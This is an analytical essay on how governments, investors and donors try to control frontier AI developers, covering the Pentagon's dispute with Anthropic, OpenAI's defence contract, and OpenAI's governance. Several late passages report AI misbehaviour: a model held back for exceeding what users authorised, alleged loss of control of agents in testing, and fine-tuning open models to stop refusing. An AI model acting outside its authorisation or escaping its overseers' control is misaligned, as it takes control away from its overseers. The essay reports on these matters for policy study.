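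A supplier below the main contractor has few rights of its own against the government. Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Holds En Banc That Only "Actual Or Prospective Bidders"* describes the case of Percipient.ai, which complained that an intelligence agency and its contractor had failed to evaluate its image-analysis software as the law required. In August 2025 the Federal Circuit held, 7 to 4, that only actual or prospective bidders for the contract could bring such a challenge. The case concerned who may contest a purchase, but a developer whose product is inside another company's platform is in a similarly weak position to control how the product is used.

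### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow all lawful uses by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

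Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum on 9 January 2026. It gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract through which it buys AI services. It also told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering the safeguards built into a model as well as the wording of its contract.

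Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By the court's account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that allows the government to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. The court later observed that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

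Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

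### Who should decide

The government argues that if the law allows a military operation, the decision should rest with officials who are accountable for it. Voters elect the president and Congress, and courts can stop officials who break the law, but nobody elects a software company's executives. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made this argument in April.

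Commanders also need to know beforehand what their equipment will do. Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An air defence crew can't work that way. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but even an offer of exceptions by phone would worry a commander. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the court gave too little weight to this uncertainty. The problem would grow if every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses and one system relied on several models.

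Anthropic said that it had never objected to any particular operation and that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The company said it objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough for work in which a mistake could kill people, and that its proposals came from knowing where its models fail.

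Anthropic argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. An agency might lawfully buy the location records of a million people but lack the staff to study them. A model could turn those records into a profile of each person, which lawmakers may never have considered when they allowed the purchase. The company also feared that Claude would collect more information about Americans than its user had intended.

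The two restrictions raise different questions. A manufacturer that won't approve its product for a job the product can't do safely is giving technical advice, and a government should have its own tests to justify overruling it. A ban on lawful surveillance is more of a political judgement, which a legislature is much better placed to make than a company, though the company can still decline to sell. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, so the legal dispute was over the additional penalties the Pentagon imposed.

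Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed terms with eight other suppliers for its classified systems, including xAI and Google. When rivals offer comparable models, a developer that refuses to allow a particular use keeps its own model out of it but probably doesn't prevent that use.

### Two courts, two statutes

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In March the California court temporarily blocked the wider restrictions. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the other designation. It gave more weight to the military's control over its AI supply during a war than to one company's financial losses.

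On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The statute in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the court found no reasonable basis for thinking Anthropic would. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The record did not show which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. The government plans to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

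The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon, two to one, on 25 September. The statute in that case is broader, applying to "any person" and covering the risk that someone may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. It accepted that the Pentagon could break with Anthropic completely instead of examining every system that used Claude.

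The two rulings seem to conflict on the facts, but both findings can be true because a developer that can't change a model after deployment can still train it beforehand to refuse requests. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit was concerned with what the company could do before delivery. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that a defence system might therefore fail when the military needed it.

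The Pentagon's own tests should have caught most refusals that mattered. Even so, at the May hearing, one of the judges in the majority called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a poor reason to exclude only one supplier, because the government conceded that other models are no different.

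Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that contractors would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. According to National Law Review, the majority's reasoning could cover any company that sends out software updates or can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The ruling gives the government a powerful threat against careless developers, but also against careful ones, whose safeguards could now be grounds for exclusion. Tillipman expects companies that fear such treatment to accept whatever the government proposes, even when the terms protect neither side.

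On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers nearly every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

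It is unclear how far down the supply chain the exclusion extends. Hegseth's first announcement covered all business with Anthropic, but government lawyers in the California case described a much narrower exclusion. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* records their statement that a contractor could still use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. The ban upheld in Washington applies to products that a contractor provides or uses in performing the contract. According to National Law Review, probably no one can yet say whether this includes an accounting tool that runs on Claude.

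### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI revealed its own agreement with the Pentagon, negotiated in a few days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the company had rushed. OpenAI has published only parts of the agreement and has not said which purchasing route it followed.

OpenAI's published terms allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and cite existing limits on government, including the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. Anthropic had wanted its two restrictions to apply even to lawful uses. OpenAI's restrictions largely follow the law, which the Pentagon interprets first and, during an operation, often alone.

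Repeating the law in a contract still has some value. OpenAI normally could not sue over a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could claim that the Pentagon had breached their agreement, and it says it could then terminate the contract. It also says the agreement fixes the cited laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later, looser directive would not give the Pentagon more freedom. Tillipman finds limited support for this in the published text. The text cites the directive on autonomous weapons with its 2023 date, but the wording that would settle the matter isn't public.

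After protests from users and from employees of OpenAI and Google, Altman announced amendments on 2 March. Under one, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The word "intentionally" leaves a large loophole. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign group's contacts and it produced a list of 400 Americans with their addresses and daily habits, the Pentagon could say it had complied because nobody had set out to watch Americans.

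Without the word, the ban would be hard to obey, because almost any large intelligence search will pick up some Americans. But the contract could define surveillance to include by-products that the user should have expected, or set rules for handling them, as Tillipman suggests. OpenAI says another amendment bars the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, from using its services without a new agreement. That limit is easier to check, because a host can usually tell which agency an account belongs to.

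OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. The model stays on cloud computers, and programs called *classifiers* monitor its use for forbidden requests. Employees with security clearances take part in the work. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over these safeguards.

The published terms don't settle whether OpenAI or the Pentagon prevails if a classifier blocks a request that a Pentagon lawyer has approved. The terms permit use for all lawful purposes, which favours the Pentagon. The same sentence mentions "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which could favour OpenAI, though it may refer only to the government's own protocols. Hegseth's January memorandum clearly favours the Pentagon. Altman has said he hopes OpenAI's models will be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", which sounds more like a commercial hope than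 a contractual right. For civilian agencies, GSA has proposed a clause that would prohibit an AI system from refusing work because of its supplier's discretionary policies.

The request stays blocked until someone resolves such a dispute. At that moment, OpenAI's control of the computers gives it more power than anything in the published contract does. It also gives OpenAI more power than Anthropic had when its model ran on the Pentagon's systems.

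### Why remedies come late

Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that believes the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and file a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. It may win money months or years later. The Act does not cover "other transaction" agreements, so the parties to one have only the dispute procedure they wrote into the agreement.

Termination is faster, but it withdraws the whole model and doesn't undo the use that caused the dispute. It also may not be possible. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

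Delay also weakens a government's control over its developer. The government can end a contract for its own convenience and order changes to the work, which few private customers can do, but neither power can recover a copied file. It can sue for damages, but only after the harm has happened. US courts generally enforce damages fixed in advance by the contract only if they reasonably estimate the government's loss, and they reject sums meant as punishment.

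That rule is a serious obstacle to making a developer careful. In the earlier example, a leak would do $10 billion of harm, and security was worth its cost to the developer only with a penalty of $1 billion. If the funder itself would bear 5% of the harm, a contract could set damages at about $500 million, half the penalty needed. The damages could not cover the other $9.5 billion, which would fall on people who are not parties to the contract.

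A funder can partly avoid the problem by holding back some of the price, such as a fifth, until the developer passes a security inspection. The funder then doesn't have to prove a loss or win a lawsuit to keep the money, and the developer has to go to court if it thinks the funder was wrong. Withholding money is no use against a developer that has already sold the model for more than the amount withheld, so the contract also needs terms that prevent the loss.

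### A contract written for containment

The parts of OpenAI's agreement that Tillipman describes deal mainly with how the Pentagon may use the model rather than how OpenAI secures it. A contract meant to control a dangerous capability would need to cover both.

| Clause | What it would require | Loss of control it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Stated purposes, and the funder's consent before each large training run or after a test result above a set level | Drift |
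| Custody | A list of who may hold the weights and where, two people's approval for any copy, and a log of every access | Diversion |
| Reuse | No sale, publication or distillation of the funded capability without consent | Diversion |
| Model changes | Notice before the developer retrains or replaces the model or alters its safeguards, and a right to keep the old version meanwhile | Drift and concealment |
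| Test results | Full results, including failures, and access for the funder's own testers | Concealment |
| Audit | Unannounced visits by qualified inspectors, and copies of original records before each payment | All three |
| Incidents | A report directly to the funder within 24 hours of suspecting a loss | Diversion |
| Flow-down | The same duties for everyone with access to the weights, which the funder can enforce directly | Diversion and drift at subcontractors |
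| Use | A list of permitted users and purposes, and a rule for requests that a safeguard blocks | Diversion and drift after delivery |
| Ending | Power to suspend access at once, proof that the developer has deleted its copies, and audit rights that outlast the contract | Diversion |

The reuse clause would cause the most argument. A company whose investors paid for most of a general-purpose model won't stop selling it because one agency paid for improvements. A funder has a better chance of restricting what it paid for, such as a version trained to attack industrial control systems, together with its special training data and tools. Even this narrower restriction will raise the price, because the developer gives up other customers. The government also needs to settle ownership before work starts, or it may have to license what it paid for, as with Maven.

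Notice of model changes should be much easier to provide. Anthropic has to train a new version of Claude to replace an old one, so it has a clear point at which to tell the customer and allow tests. Giving notice is harder for hosted services. Goussac and Boulanin point out that a supplier may update such a service continuously, while traditional purchasing assumes a finished product that officials can test and certify once.

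A contract can impose duties that last as long as the system does. In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, proposes requiring manufacturers to accept a new legal review whenever a system changes beyond a certain threshold, and to make any changes the review requires. Allenhöfer also wants governments to give credit for features such as auditability when they score bids. Otherwise, a company that spends money on these features can lose to a cheaper rival that didn't.

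The Pentagon fairly complains that nobody can telephone a developer during an attack, and the rule for blocked requests has to address this. The Pentagon and the developer could agree on urgent exceptions before deployment and test the model with those exceptions in place. For other requests, the safeguard could stay in place until a named senior official overrides it in writing, with a copy to an inspector outside the chain of command. The government would still make the final decision, but there would be a record of it. A developer might reasonably insist that nobody can override the safeguards on some abilities, such as designing a biological weapon.

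Some contract clauses require developers to promise things that no one can ensure. A developer can guarantee that its model has no secret loyalties, but if neither the developer nor the government knows how to find them, the guarantee only determines who pays if it proves false.

Few agencies could get all ten clauses, and only a negotiated contract or an other transaction agreement gives them much chance. An agency with limited bargaining power should probably put custody, incident reports and flow-down first, because it can't reverse the loss of the weights. The Pentagon has more bargaining power than most agencies, and within months it persuaded several leading developers to accept its terms for classified work. The public record doesn't show whether it pressed them as hard on securing their weights as on its own freedom to use the models.

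### Ukraine's closer contact with developers

Ukraine has tried to speed up purchasing by bringing soldiers and developers together. It turned to cheap drones because it was short of tanks and artillery, according to Goussac and Boulanin. Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukraine uses AI that lets some drones carry out part of an attack alone. Ukraine first relied mainly on imports and donations, then shifted towards domestic manufacturers, which still use mostly foreign components. In April 2023 the government set up Brave1 to connect the military with developers and investors and help new products reach operational testing quickly.

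A funder this close to the work can see things directly that a US agency might have to use a contract to find out. Soldiers soon learn whether the software does what its maker promised, and the maker can hear about a failure in time to fix it. But success in battle doesn't show how well a company guards its code or who else has a copy. A start-up may also have few assets to lose if it is careless. Taking these risks may make sense for a country fighting for survival, but it would be much harder to justify for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

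Goussac and Boulanin don't present Ukraine as typical, and they found it hard to determine how states apply their promises about responsible AI when they speed up purchasing. They advise governments to keep their own capacity to test suppliers' claims and to publish what they expect before asking for bids, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test procedures. Governments could also publish their terms for custody of the weights. Developers would then know that their rivals faced the same terms, which they can't know when each negotiates in private. A company that doesn't need government customers could still ignore these terms.

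## What investors and donors can and cannot control

A developer that can ignore government customers usually still needs investors, who often see more of a company than its customers do. But most of investors' rights exist to protect their money, and few apply to how the company trains, secures or releases a model.

### The rights that come with money

An investor in a private company usually negotiates some of these rights:

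| Right | What it usually covers | When it can affect safety |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Electing directors, approving mergers and changing the company's charter | When enough shareholders want directors who will put safety first |
| Board seat | Strategy, budgets and the choice of chief executive | When the board, and not the managers, decides on training runs and releases |
| Veto | New shares, large debts or a sale of the company | When the investor has negotiated a veto over a safety decision |
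| Information rights | Accounts and budgets | When the list includes security reports and test results |
| Staged payments | Money that the company receives only after meeting a target | When one of the targets is a security review |
| Exit | Selling the shares or refusing to invest again | When the company would struggle to replace the money |

A board seat gives an investor the closest view of the developer, but usually only one vote among many. Directors also owe their legal duty to the company, whoever appointed them, and often can't repeat what they hear. A veto gives more control, but standard vetoes cover events that could reduce the value of the investor's shares. An investor could ask for a veto over large training runs or over moving the model weights to a new data centre, though few developers would readily agree.

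Staged payments can change how a company is run. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, made part of its 2025 investment in OpenAI depend on a restructuring that removed the cap on investors' returns. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it missed the year-end deadline. An investor could also tie payments to security, much as a government can withhold part of a contract's price.

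An investor can put only limited pressure on a developer by withdrawing. When an investor sells its shares, the buyer pays the investor, so the developer loses no money, and the investor gives up its votes and its access to inside information. Refusing to invest in the next round hurts the developer only if the developer can't find the money elsewhere.

Suppose an investor offers $500 million on condition that the developer spends $20 million of it on security, which the developer thinks is a waste. If nobody else will invest, the developer accepts, because the remaining $480 million is much better than nothing. If a rival investor offers $490 million for the same shares with no conditions, the developer takes the rival's offer. The first investor can then impose only conditions that cost the developer less than $10 million.

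The best-known developers have many funders competing to back them. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors could regain some power if they all insisted on the same security conditions, but each would be tempted to drop the conditions to get into a popular funding round. An investor that bears little of the harm from a leak may not want the conditions at all.

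### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, tried to gain direct influence over safety at OpenAI, which was then purely a non-profit. It recommended a grant of $30 million, paid at $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

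Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on the research the money would pay for. It thought transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then have far more influence than groups working only on reducing risk. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because it thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. By 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreements, but it thought new ones might arise.

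Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for more research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Open Philanthropy would review the partnership informally each year and more thoroughly after three years. Renewal would depend mainly on whether OpenAI was reducing the risks from AI or the partnership was helping it to do so. The published case mentions no veto over research or releases, so Karnofsky would have to persuade the other directors.

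Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and little is known about what the seat achieved. Supporters have said his presence led to improvements they can't describe because of confidentiality. Directors normally keep such things private, so the silence isn't evidence of failure, but outsiders can't give much weight to undisclosed benefits.

Critics argue that the grant helped OpenAI build dangerous capabilities sooner. Without it, OpenAI might have had to accept worse terms from someone else or run fewer expensive experiments. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money anyway, since its founding backers had pledged far more, and that having less cash might only have made it turn to commercial investors earlier.

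If OpenAI could easily have replaced the $30 million, the grant probably did little to speed it up, but the threat of withholding the money was also weak. The grant's value would then depend on how persuasive Karnofsky was. By July 2019, before the grant's three years were over, Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, more than 30 times as much.

Personal ties also complicated the relationship. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Ties like these can help a funder hear about problems early, but they also make it harder to withdraw funding.

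### Most donors fund smaller projects

Donors who worry about AI mostly support small research groups, so it is fair to object that they rarely fund a frontier developer they could lose control of. Open Philanthropy's account of its $30 million grant to OpenAI supports this objection. Open Philanthropy expected the grant's size to surprise readers and included a section on why it was so much larger than its other grants in the field. Today $30 million would be about one six-thousandth of the venture capital linked to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and it is hard to imagine either company giving up a board seat for that amount.

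The objection is much weaker for dangerous capabilities in general, because a small team can download an open-weight model and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, or to design viruses, for a tiny fraction of what the original model cost to develop.

A donor also has more power over a small team than over a frontier developer. Open Philanthropy said it was often reluctant to provide too large a share of an organisation's budget, and that it was more comfortable with the share it provided to OpenAI than with the share it provided to some other grantees. A donor that pays most of a group's costs can insist on a review before the group publishes any model weights and make next year's money depend on it, but the threat of losing that money also gives the group more reason to hide its mistakes.

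### Microsoft's returns and the AGI clause

Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Terms announced that month valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion, or 27% of the company (OpenAI, 2025). The stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, which reduced Microsoft's share by about a sixth.

Most of Microsoft's published rights are commercial, covering its licence to OpenAI's technology, its share of OpenAI's revenue and the sale of OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The October 2025 terms mention "appropriate safety guardrails" for the most advanced models without defining them. They also permit OpenAI to publish the weights of models that meet certain capability criteria. That rule affects releases, but it was probably meant to protect the value of Microsoft's licence.

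Microsoft's greatest known influence on who ran OpenAI did not depend on its formal rights. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him. Nearly the whole staff threatened to leave, and the threat was credible because Microsoft had enough money and computers to rebuild the laboratory elsewhere. Within days the board took Altman back.

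Microsoft invested in OpenAI, but from 2019 one clause let it license only technology that fell short of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The non-profit would decide what to do with anything more powerful, and could choose not to sell it.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through several versions. The charter's definition of AGI was too vague for a contract. According to documents reported in December 2024, the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could earn the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A court could apply that definition more easily, but it has little to do with danger, because a very good accounting program might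 meet it and a model that designs viruses might never earn anything.

Originally, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early, according to Fortune. Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. A verified declaration would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of revenue. But Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI, so a declaration would no longer keep the most powerful systems from Microsoft.

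In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the AGI clause with fixed dates. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

The original clause was a weak safeguard. It would have kept a dangerous model from Microsoft without requiring OpenAI to secure it, and it depended on OpenAI announcing that it had built such a model. With fixed dates, the companies at least don't have to argue over what counts as AGI. The April agreement also lets OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider, so more companies' computers will probably hold its model weights. Microsoft's licence covers weights too, so a thief could also steal them from Microsoft.

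### Musk's attempt to enforce a purpose

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He gave about $38 million through an intermediary, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts his donations at about $44 million. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, arguing that they had broken a commitment to keep the lab a non-profit.

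Musk's two main claims were breach of charitable trust (that OpenAI took money for a charitable purpose and then abandoned that purpose) and unjust enrichment (that its leaders profited unfairly). He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure undone.

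On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, an advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. Musk had argued that the time limit should start when he discovered the alleged misconduct, but no juror accepted this. He said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor of xAI, which Musk founded in 2023.

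The verdict against Musk was about timing, according to University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. The case shows how easily donors can lose the chance to enforce a purpose, not that they can never enforce one. An organization's drift from its purpose is often hard for a donor to see until years later. Musk waited too long even though OpenAI
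 had publicly announced its profit-making subsidiary in 2019.

The trial would also have had to settle whether Musk's messages with OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust. A donor can avoid that question with a written agreement that states the gift's purpose, requires regular reports and reserves the right to sue. In the United States, donors who haven't reserved that right usually have to leave enforcement to a state attorney general. Even a donor who wins may recover only money, which would not remove a capability the developer has already built.

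### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

The attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened at OpenAI. In December 2024 the company proposed to end its non-profit's control of its business by turning the business into a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware non-profit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". After the two attorneys general objected, OpenAI kept the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in charge of the new company.

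The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI gives the Foundation several powers:

- It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- It can veto a sale of the company, a change to its mission or the creation of new shares that elect directors.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including halting a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit.
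- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
- The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board, but can attend the company's board meetings and receives what its directors receive.

The first two resemble ordinary investor rights. The committee's powers go much further, and Open Philanthropy's published terms included no comparable powers. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the change, called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). But it regretted that the duty to ignore profits doesn't explicitly cover other decisions, such as lobbying.

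The main weakness is that mostly the same people sit on the Foundation's board and the company's, so most of the Foundation's directors would have to overrule a decision they had helped to make. The advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* counted two of the Foundation's 11 directors who don't also sit on the company's board. They are Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, and Paul Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy, who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second such director.

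Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control is "illusory" because the non-profit has never imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal in 2023 is arguably an exception, but its quick reversal supports Weissman's conclusion. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model that did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). Parks attributes the decision to the company, so it isn't evidence that the committee has used its power.

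Shareholders can also remove directors, by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any year. Not For Private Gain warns that shareholders could target directors they think care too much about the mission. In October 2025 the Foundation held 26% of the shares, so if votes follow shares and everyone votes, removing a director against its wishes would have taken 90% of the remaining shares. Microsoft alone could have blocked it. Removal would become easier as the company issues new stock and the Foundation's share shrinks, but shareholders still can't choose the replacement.

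A second financial worry is that the Foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which Not For Private Gain thinks could bias the committee towards speed. The price would have to grow by about 16.6% a year. If a halt kept it flat for the first year, it would have to grow by 17.9% a year over the other 14, so the incentive to avoid a halt is weak at the start. Close to the deadline, with the price just short of the target, a halt could make the Foundation lose all of the extra shares.

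The committee's power over releases would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because the models involved were experimental and OpenAI was still testing them. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded a more secure test environment, but only if it had known about the weakness. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI itself learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

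### What the attorneys general can enforce

The 2025 agreement gives California regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to give up control of the company or change its mission. The state can also hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the state time to go to court before the change happens. That matters because the Foundation's main powers last only as long as it keeps a special class of shares, which its board can give up.

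Both states have gone beyond meetings. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about a year after approving the restructuring. California sued both the Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to change OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the risky ones.

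The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that the company has shared information constructively. If the state is right, it still lacked a clear view of OpenAI's testing after more than a year of oversight under the agreement.

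California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to businesses without a charitable parent. The case may therefore never test the promises OpenAI made in 2025, but it could establish a way to act against developers that made no such promises.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it protects its purpose differently. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that pay no dividends but let them elect some of the directors. Anthropic designed the trust to elect more directors over time, and eventually a majority.

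The trustees have no reason to favour a higher share price, which is an advantage over a foundation that owns a quarter of the company. But they have no published power to halt a release. They can only choose directors and hope those directors act, which is slow when a release is imminent. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's public statements about its dispute with the Pentagon did not mention the trust, so outsiders can't tell whether it had any part in the company's most important decision of 2026.

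Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue if a public benefit corporation neglects its purpose. They need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Shareholders with stakes that large usually want higher profits, so few are likely to bring such a case. OpenAI has been preparing to list its shares, after which a donor could gain the right to sue by buying $2 million worth. Winning would be harder, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve.

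### How the United States restricts its investors

The US government limits investors' choice of developers by forbidding some investments, mainly in China. The Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program took effect on 2 January 2025. Egan, Leiter and colleagues explain in *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* that the program bans some investments in Chinese companies that work on certain advanced technologies and requires investors to report others.

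For AI, the regulation bars Americans from investing in a Chinese developer if its system is meant for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use. It also bars investment if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Americans must report other investments if training took more than 10²³ operations, or if the system is meant for cybersecurity or for controlling robots. A smaller model that finds software flaws can therefore fall under the reporting rule instead of the ban. The report isn't due until 30 days after the deal closes, when the developer already has the money.

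The biggest exception lets Americans buy publicly traded shares, as long as they get no more than the usual rights of a small shareholder. The Treasury clarified in December 2025 that this includes new shares of the same kind sold by a company that is already listed, so the company can still raise money from Americans. They may have a right to nominate directors if similar shareholders have it too, but not a right to appoint one. The rules therefore restrict influence more than money. This makes sense if the worry is that American investors bring expertise and contacts, but it also prevents them from using a board seat to learn how a Chinese developer secures its models.

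The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, puts the programme into statute. It adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered, hypersonic systems to the technologies covered, and supercomputing to the investments that must be reported. It also lets the president sanction some Chinese companies in defence and surveillance. The changes take effect only when the Treasury issues new regulations, which it must do by 13 March 2027, and the 2025 rules apply until then. Egan and colleagues, lawyers who advise investors, expect little change in practice.

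The programme's rules do not depend on how carefully a developer works. The ban applies to a Chinese laboratory even if its security is excellent, and an American can fund a careless laboratory in California or France without reporting anything. The rules were written for investments, so they do not cover research grants or donations. A Chinese developer can also replace American money with money from elsewhere unless other governments adopt similar rules. The Act encourages them to do so, and the European Union has been considering it.

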